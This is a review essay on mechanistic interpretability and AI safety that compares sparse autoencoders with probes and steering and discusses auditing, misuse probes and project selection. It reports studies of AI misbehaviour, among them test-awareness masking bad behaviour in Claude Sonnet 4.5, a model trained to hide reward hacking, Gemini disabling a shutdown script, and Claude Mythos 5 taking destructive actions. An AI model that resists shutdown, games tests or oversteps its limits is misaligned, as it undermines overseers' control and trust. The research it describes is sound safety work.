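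A low test score may not mean the knowledge is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a small advantage on this kind of test is weak evidence that SAEs make a model safer.

For steering, the most systematic comparison came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models, and drew the concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, they tried to make the model work it into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was

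3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a soup recipe therefore gets no credit.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in text, using the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as for the harmful-intent probes. Some of the average results were:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
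|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE. Taking the difference between two averages, one of the simplest ways to get a steering vector, also did better than the SAE on both tasks.

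The detection results suggest that bad feature labels were part of the problem. When the team used labelled examples to choose a feature, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the detection test was probably easy. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features differently, by matching them to the tags, such as "baseball", that people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the SAE features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting.

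This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score on Wu and colleagues' concepts instead of training LoRA on their own, simpler ones. Prompting scored higher on the simpler concepts than on Wu and colleagues' concepts, so LoRA probably would have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features partly for signs that they would steer well. Their study shows that some SAE features are much more useful than the AxBench average, but not that a typical one is. They call steering with features "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

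### Where SAEs succeeded

SAEs did better at suggesting things to investigate. In one of the best examples, Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names. The same features responded to players, films, cities and songs, which was evidence of a general mechanism for recognising entities. Few people would have thought to look for one in this form. SAEs also helped auditors find a model's hidden goal.

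The name-recognition result depended less on unsupervised discovery than it may seem, because Ferrando and colleagues had sorted the names into known and unknown before they looked for features. A probe trained on the same labels might also have found the distinction. The SAE's advantage was that it gave the team a few candidate directions to inspect and then use for steering.

Smith and colleagues considered the other successes too narrow to justify so much work. In one, researchers used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The task was clear and the comparison fair, but regular expressions are an unusually simple concept, and an SAE could easily learn a dedicated feature for it.

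### What Google DeepMind concluded, and the objections

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says it made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE research. The team wanted to know whether SAEs could make any activation readable, but six months of work after *Towards Monosemanticity* taught it little about this. It showed that SAEs still worked on larger models, and it reduced their reconstruction error. Perfect reconstruction would have been an excellent result, but nobody expected it, and no one could say how small the error had to be for SAEs to be useful.

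The team says it learned far more from proxy tasks such as detecting harmful intent. It still regards SAEs as powerful for finding things nobody has thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose. It moved most of its effort elsewhere because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

Sam Marks, who worked on the hidden-goal experiment, objected that detecting harmful intent was the wrong test. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into readable concepts might not produce a better classifier, because using only a few concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier generalise better. He also counted an ordinary probe as a method that needs no interpretability, since its user never has to understand the direction it finds. If such a probe solves the task, he argued,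 people should be less confident in interpretability as a whole, not only in SAEs.

Nanda replied that the decision rested on much more than this one experiment. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had shown technical defects such as missing features, and the successes were mostly niche. He argued that uses for SAEs should have been easier to find if they were as good as people had hoped. Marks is probably right that the experiment could not show whether SAEs had found the model's real concepts. But the team had predicted that SAEs would help with this task and had partly justified its investment by such benefits, so the failure was a good reason to invest less.

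Marks suggested testing interpretability where researchers can't collect data that separates good reasoning from bad. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it expects a human to believe, and its answers would be the same either way whenever the human is right. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often lack data that separates good reasoning from bad if they put as much effort into collecting it as they would into interpretability.

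SAEs may also have been too new to judge conclusively. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which researchers can fix. They still encourage work on specific flaws, as long as it doesn't consist mainly of improving sparsity and accuracy scores. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also says that future SAEs could be useful even if current ones are not. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering with existing SAEs, which gives this view some support.

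Youth doesn't explain why researchers took so long to make simple comparisons. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one researcher recalled a 2023 MATS project that found the difference between two averages worked very well for both classification and steering. The results appeared only as one figure in a later paper, and the team never compared the method with SAEs, which others were just beginning to develop. Publishing the results more prominently might have led people to test SAEs against the method sooner.

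### A second look at neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the problem that SAEs were supposed to solve. He had helped produce some of that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit like it.

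According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, he also now believes the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He blames much of the remaining confusion in Inception v1 on its design. When he trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

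Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used different tools and a different model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". He treats this as one concept that expanded, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count several. He warns that the figure is a rough guide and changes depending on how weak activations are treated.

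In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this argument on another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so researchers may be able to ignore most weak activations. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

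Even a small share of important neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Nobody would be able to follow all of them, even if each one were perfectly readable.

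*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) came from Anthropic, which had helped make SAEs popular. It looked at what neurons add to a model's output, while earlier research had mostly looked at what makes them fire. One neuron fires on questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", which is the evangelist's name and the first word of the tool's name, "John the Ripper".

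In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts without counting towards the 1%. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts usually involve many neurons, but those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

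*Media Monitor* also reports strong doubts about Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Wu's co-authors on AxBench, considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since knowing what each neuron does is only a small part of knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

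If the new findings hold up, researchers had less reason than they thought to train an SAE before studying a model. SAEs still have a use, because many of them, including those in AxBench, are applied to the running total of activations that passes between layers. Many neurons and attention components add to this total, so it can mix many concepts even if each neuron represents only one. Researchers still need an SAE or some other method to separate those concepts.

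Neurons also seem to share some of SAEs' practical limits. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap published these comparisons on the same day as their case for neurons, whereas AxBench, which made similar comparisons for SAEs, appeared 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

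## Has interpretability made AI systems safer so far?

SAEs did poorly on several practical tests, but companies have used simpler interpretability techniques on commercial AI systems. Google uses probes to spot people asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has used steering vectors to check whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Nobody seems to have measured whether these uses prevented any harm. The available evidence comes from experiments, companies' reports on their own models, and studies of how interpretability influences other research.

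### Influence on other research

The main measurement of interpretability's influence concerns research on language processing, not safety. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on the subject. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. They count as interpretability research any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work, a definition that includes much more than the study of model internals.

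Most citations to these papers came from outside the subfield. Of the respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or may be thinking of the average paper while outsiders think of the famous ones.

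The team also examined the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability. The search engine Semantic Scholar automatically marks some citations as highly influential, and by this measure 22 of the 50 papers drew heavily on at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably did not drive the most influential work. Its effect was clearer on less famous papers. Among outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, about a third proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias.

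Many people would count less biased models as safer, but a citation doesn't show that any product became less biased. The citation data also leave out the blog posts where researchers publish much of their mechanistic work. One survey respondent objected to being asked whether interpretability was useful at all rather than whether it was the best use of limited time and money. Anyone deciding what safety research to fund needs an answer to the second question.

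### A safety test that stopped working

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students and can delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its perfect score might be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 independently, had a similar concern about the model's low rates of deception.

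Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how interpretability researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair consisted of a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and a statement that it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the scenarios.

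Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, but for most directions the rate was 5% or less. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was probably not just a result of general damage to the model. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions combined the idea of a test with the idea of behaving ethically, in which case the steering would have weakened both.

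The 8% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Even if only one direction had been tested, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 15%. The effect also depended on the scenario. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

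Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved. Even under the most effective steering, it misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4 in these scenarios. Anthropic also pointed out that the model may not have been deceiving anyone, because noticing a test could have reminded it of its ethical principles.

Simpler methods produced much of this result. Reading the model's answers was enough to show that it suspected a test. Google DeepMind reports that the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless here. That is a little too harsh, because SAEs helped Anthropic find which concepts had become more active during training. In separate, longer audits, steering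 against the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to train on user data marked "do not use".

The obvious alternative to steering is to write more realistic scenarios, but Google DeepMind expects that to become very difficult as models improve.

The case reaches the second step on the three-step scale of safety claims, which is success on a safety-relevant task. It falls just short of the third, which is a changed decision about a real model. The experiment affected how much Anthropic could trust its own safety tests, but it does not seem to have changed the model or delayed its release.

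### Searching for a hidden goal

In their 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the automatic grader used in its training, and to hide that it was doing so. The flawed grader rewarded odd habits, such as recommending films or putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified the goal. A United Nations University summary credits sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with helping auditors connect the odd behaviour to training documents that described the flaws.

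Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, also produced clues. An auditor can make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or have it complete a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original study, the first method revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. If samples are independent, an auditor has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one leak after 200 samples with the first method or 20 with the second. The auditor would still have to recognise the leak, but sampling takes little compute.

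Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built an open copy of the model and trained it to resist questioning. Both methods failed almost completely on this copy. One SAE feature still fired when the copy exploited the flaws, even though nobody had trained the SAE on it, but the feature also fired on chemistry and other technical subjects. The team did not repeat the blinded search, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

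A single model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made up to ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Some of the results were:

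| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped mainly with the easiest models. These had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The five tools raised success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a skilled human might get more out of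 these tools.

Black-box methods can succeed simply because a model explains itself when asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by applying a hidden rule to ten facts. In one setting, a rule might depend on whether logging was on and how closely people were supervising the model. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and predicted the rest.

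When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These were gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

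0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2).

The gain here is the difference between the best possible accuracy with and without the tool. *I* is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decisions, beyond what the agent already has from the examples and the explanation. If the model has explained its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. White-box tools can therefore help most when auditors can't rely on a model's explanation, but in this experiment even the best ones helped little.

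All these studies used models with planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the models, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviours that develop naturally. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game with models that deliberately underperformed, and found probes and SAEs useful but prone to error.

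These experiments belong on the second step of the scale, and their results were mixed. The original game may have contributed indirectly to the third step, since Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say that methods developed for the game informed later audits of production models.

### Probes and steering in commercial products

The clearest example of the third step is a misuse monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every request works well but could double the cost of running the service. A probe avoids most of the added cost.

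The team's best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the team sent only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. The team designed probes that use the highest score of any token, so that harmless text doesn't dilute the signal. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, so interpretability research has helped add a safeguard to a real product. But the new methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the probes. And anyone who agrees with Sam Marks that ordinary probes don't require interpretability wouldn't credit the field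 with this safeguard.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and gives every token a harm score. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, which may explain part of its lead.

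In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. That estimate counts an attack as blocked even if the probe flags it only at the end of the model's response, when a user might already have seen some of the harmful text. False alarms could also be a problem. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe flags 93% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary traffic should trigger fewer false alarms than this, because the harmless conversations in the validation set were deliberately challenging. These tests put the probe on the second step, and its use with live customers would put it on the third.

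Steering has also nearly reached ordinary users, though the safety benefit is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced it would sometimes steer Claude Fable 5 away from helping to develop frontier AI models without telling the user. After strong criticism, the company switched within 48 hours to visibly passing such requests to an older model. Mowshowitz thinks the restriction may have been partly about competition. Steering can therefore change what a product does without making anyone safer, possibly without users knowing.

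Anthropic has continued to look for test awareness inside its models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internals showed it privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. These measurements help evaluators judge how far to trust a good test result, so they rank about the same on the scale as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

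The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 offers something closer to the kind of diagnosis Google DeepMind hopes interpretability can provide. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. If so, the actions weren't simple confusion, and teaching the model the rules would probably not be enough. The finding would reach the third step if it led Anthropic to retrain or restrict the model differently.

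### The verdict of Barez and colleagues

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues examined whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They concluded that it can help with particular tasks, but that nobody has shown it makes systems safer in general. They recommend mechanistic interpretability as a safeguard alongside behavioural tests and safety training. In the near term, they expect it to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. That prediction is stronger than the auditing results justify, since black-box tools found more of the planted behaviours in AuditBench.

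Their greatest concern is false confidence. Suppose researchers examine 30% of a model's computations, find no mechanism for deception, and report that none exists. The mechanism could be in the other 70%. If they had first thought there was a 10% chance that the model contained one, and it was equally likely to be anywhere, a perfect search of the 30% should lower their estimate only to

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%.

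In practice the search would be imperfect, so the estimate should fall even less. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and with what tools.

An explanation can fit every experiment so far and still be incomplete, so examining more of the network does not remove the problem. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A second group argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third group found gaps in both. An explanation of deception in a commercial model would be much harder to check, because these networks were tiny and their task was precisely defined.

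Tools can also stop working without anyone noticing. A steering vector that no longer has an effect produces no error message, so its users may keep relying on it. Barez and colleagues recommend continuous checks on live data and a second safeguard that doesn't depend on interpretability.

They warn that demanding complete understanding before release could delay useful products and the lessons learned from using them. They ask investors to estimate how much safety interpretability would add compared with other uses of the same resources. Kramár and colleagues provide part of this estimate by comparing the accuracy and running cost of probes with those of language models. A full estimate would also include the researchers' time and the harm each method prevents.

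### The sceptics, and what has changed since they wrote

Stephen Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that researchers should judge interpretability tools by their practical value to engineers, and that few tools had proved competitive with other methods. Mosbach and colleagues' survey is only partial evidence against this, because it shows that researchers use ideas from interpretability, not that engineers use its tools. The Gemini probes are better evidence, because they do a job that engineers need done and do it with less compute than the alternative. But probes are among the oldest and simplest tools in the field, so Casper's objection still applies to most work on SAEs and circuits.

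In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability might improve safety. He found most of them unconvincing and argued that other kinds of safety work could often achieve the same goals more easily. The hidden-goal game and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment have since made some of these routes to safety more plausible. But AuditBench supports his argument about other kinds of safety work, and Barez and colleagues share his worry that interpretability could create a false sense of security.

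Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that modern AI models are too complex for people to reduce to simple mechanisms, and favour studying their higher-level representations. Potts (2025) responds to a similar argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says that biologists aren't discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

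Researchers can observe and alter a network far more easily than an organism, as Potts rightly says, but complete access doesn't make a system simple enough to follow, especially when hundreds of thousands of neurons may contribute to a single token. The successes since then fit Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice quite well, because probes and contrasting prompts find useful representations without tracing the mechanisms behind them. Their objection is still strong against ambitious interpretability but weak against these simpler methods.

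Potts also answers people who think AI needs engineering more than analysis, comparing them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. He answers the claim that interpretability has never improved models by saying that Zeiler and Fergus used their 2013 visualisations to build a better image classifier. Both replies defend the field's scientific and practical value, but making a model more capable doesn't necessarily make it safer.

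Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story to cite. He gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

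Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 results the following month, after one of its behavioural tests had failed in a similar way. The Gemini probes followed in January 2026. Potts could now cite both, although in the Sonnet 4.5 case the first warning came from the model's written answers.

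## Should a project start from a safety task or from curiosity?

Most of interpretability's practical successes so far came from applying simple techniques to a clear problem. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks, used this observation to develop advice on choosing projects. It recommends that researchers start from a safety task or, if they start from curiosity, test their findings on a task before going much further.

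The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, for two reasons, and thinks either would justify much of its approach. First, regular feedback speeds up research, even if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) is 20 years away. Second, the team thinks AGI might arrive within two to five years, and it especially values work that would be ready by then.

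### From a safety goal to a measurable task

A project that starts from a safety problem has four steps:

1. Write down a theory of change.
2. Choose an intermediate goal within it, which the team calls a North Star. It usually concerns future models, so nobody can study it directly.
3. Find a proxy task on today's models that shows progress towards the goal.
4. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Develop a new method only if these fail.

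The theory of change usually stays the same throughout a project, while the goal and the task can change. Researchers check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, fails this check.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this procedure in a MATS project that the team supervised. Fine-tuning can teach a model the wrong lesson if an irrelevant cue always accompanies the right answer. If every nurse in the training data is a woman, for example, the model may learn to identify nurses by gender. Developers can often add counterexamples, but some cues are hard to remove. For instance, every example might contain hints that a very capable model could use to detect that it is in training. The intermediate goal was to control what a model learns when developers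 can't remove a cue. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang trained models on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the models from learning it without changing the data.

Several methods and datasets failed. One method changed the training updates, removing the part that pointed along the unwanted concept. The method that worked removed the concept from the model's activations instead. For a direction *d* of length 1, the operation is

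*x* → *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*,

which keeps everything in the activation *x* except the part that lies along *d*. The model can't use the concept to get the right answer during training, so it has to learn something else. The method also prevented some cases of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The fixed task let the researchers reject bad ideas quickly but left them free to try any method.

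The fourth step can end a project early. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after the user asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team stopped without looking at any activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

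A researcher who follows this advice could spend months on safety without doing any interpretability. Google DeepMind's team accepts that but still recommends choosing problems where work on a model's internals is likely to help. Sam Marks proposes a test for such problems in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*.

### How a proxy task can mislead

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that works only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

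A detector like this can be worse than none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. Releasing a scheming model would do 100 units of harm. Retraining would cost 5 units and would certainly fix the problem. Without a detector, the developer should retrain, because releasing the model would cost 10 units on average. Now suppose the developer has a detector that catches 80% of scheming models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If the developer retrains only after an alarm, the average cost is

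0.17 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.85,

where 0.17 is the chance of an alarm and 0.02 is the chance of releasing a schemer that the detector missed. But if the detector catches 80% of schemers on the benchmark and only 30% of real ones, the average cost becomes

0.12 × 5 + 0.07 × 100 = 7.60.

The developer would have done better to ignore the detector and retrain.

The calculation requires a specific decision, the possible states of the model and the harm each mistake would cause. Most proxy tasks lack these. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for pragmatic research won't reduce the confusion about what works until researchers formally define a "concrete task". Researchers can't always quantify the harm, but even rough estimates would show which errors a proxy task needs to measure. In this example, the number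 of missed schemers matters far more than the number of false alarms.

Google DeepMind's team suggests that researchers keep asking how the task could differ from the real goal, and that they test their methods on different kinds of data. Researchers can also make the task harder in ways that resemble the future. For instance, people may be unable to judge what a superhuman model writes, so researchers could avoid reading a current model's answers themselves and show them only to a weaker model. If no good proxy exists, the team usually prefers to wait. For example, it thinks deception by models that reason in vectors instead of words is an extremely important problem, but that too little is known about what such models will look like.

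Even a task the team admires, in which auditors searched for a model's hidden goal, has flaws. The auditors' dataset included a few obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful investigations amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, which might not exist in a real case. Barez and colleagues list the accuracy of proxies among the field's open problems.

### Curiosity with a time limit

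Google DeepMind's team also supports projects that begin with curiosity, on three conditions. The first is a promising setting, one that resembles future systems in important ways and where progress would be useful under several theories of change. Reasoning models qualify, as do real cases of deception by deployed models. Toy models, very small language models and model organisms don't qualify by default, because researchers may study quirks that appear nowhere else. The team will still support projects on them if there is a convincing goal and proxy task. This is almost the opposite of the Bau Lab course, which has students use the smallest model that shows a behaviour.

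The second condition is a time limit. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working, though the limit should be longer when experiments are slow. Every few days, the researchers ask what they have learned, and at the deadline they ideally talk to somebody outside the project. They can extend the project once, with a new deadline.

At the end of a project, the researchers have to show that their insight predicts something, and the prediction shouldn't rely only on interpretability concepts. An SAE feature that looks as if it represents awareness of being tested is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if a steering vector made from prompts about testing changes how often a model attempts blackmail.

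Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's MATS project worked this way. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model from which its developers had made it. For each token in the reasoning model's answers, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the KL divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

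where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that the two models give to possible next token *i*. If the models agree, *D* is zero. If one gives "Wait" a 50% chance and the other gives it 2%, and they otherwise agree about the remaining options, *D* is about 1.27 (using natural logarithms).

The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, including those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back to check its work. When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it checked the work quite well. They suspected that the base model already had this skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model occasionally triggered a steering vector when it was time to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

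The researchers couldn't have chosen this task at the start, because they didn't yet have the idea it tests. But a task chosen afterwards is easier to pass. For example, Ferrando and colleagues' study of known and unknown names, which Google DeepMind's team also describes as exploratory, ended by testing whether steering changed how often a model declined to answer. Many vectors could do that just by disrupting the model. The team finds the result convincing because the researchers searched for features without reference to refusals, so they hadn't selected features for passing the test. Other exploratory projects could use the same safeguard.

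Nobody seems to have tested whether two weeks is a good limit. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. If a team works on one idea at a time, the number of promising ideas it finds in a year is roughly

(52 / *t*) × *g* × *s*(*t*),

where *t* is the limit in weeks, *g* is the share of ideas that are good, and *s*(*t*) is the share of good ideas that show promise within the limit. This ignores the time needed to finish the good projects. A two-week limit allows 26 attempts a year, and a ten-week limit allows about five. If every good idea shows promise within ten weeks, the shorter limit finds more of them as long as over a fifth show promise within two.

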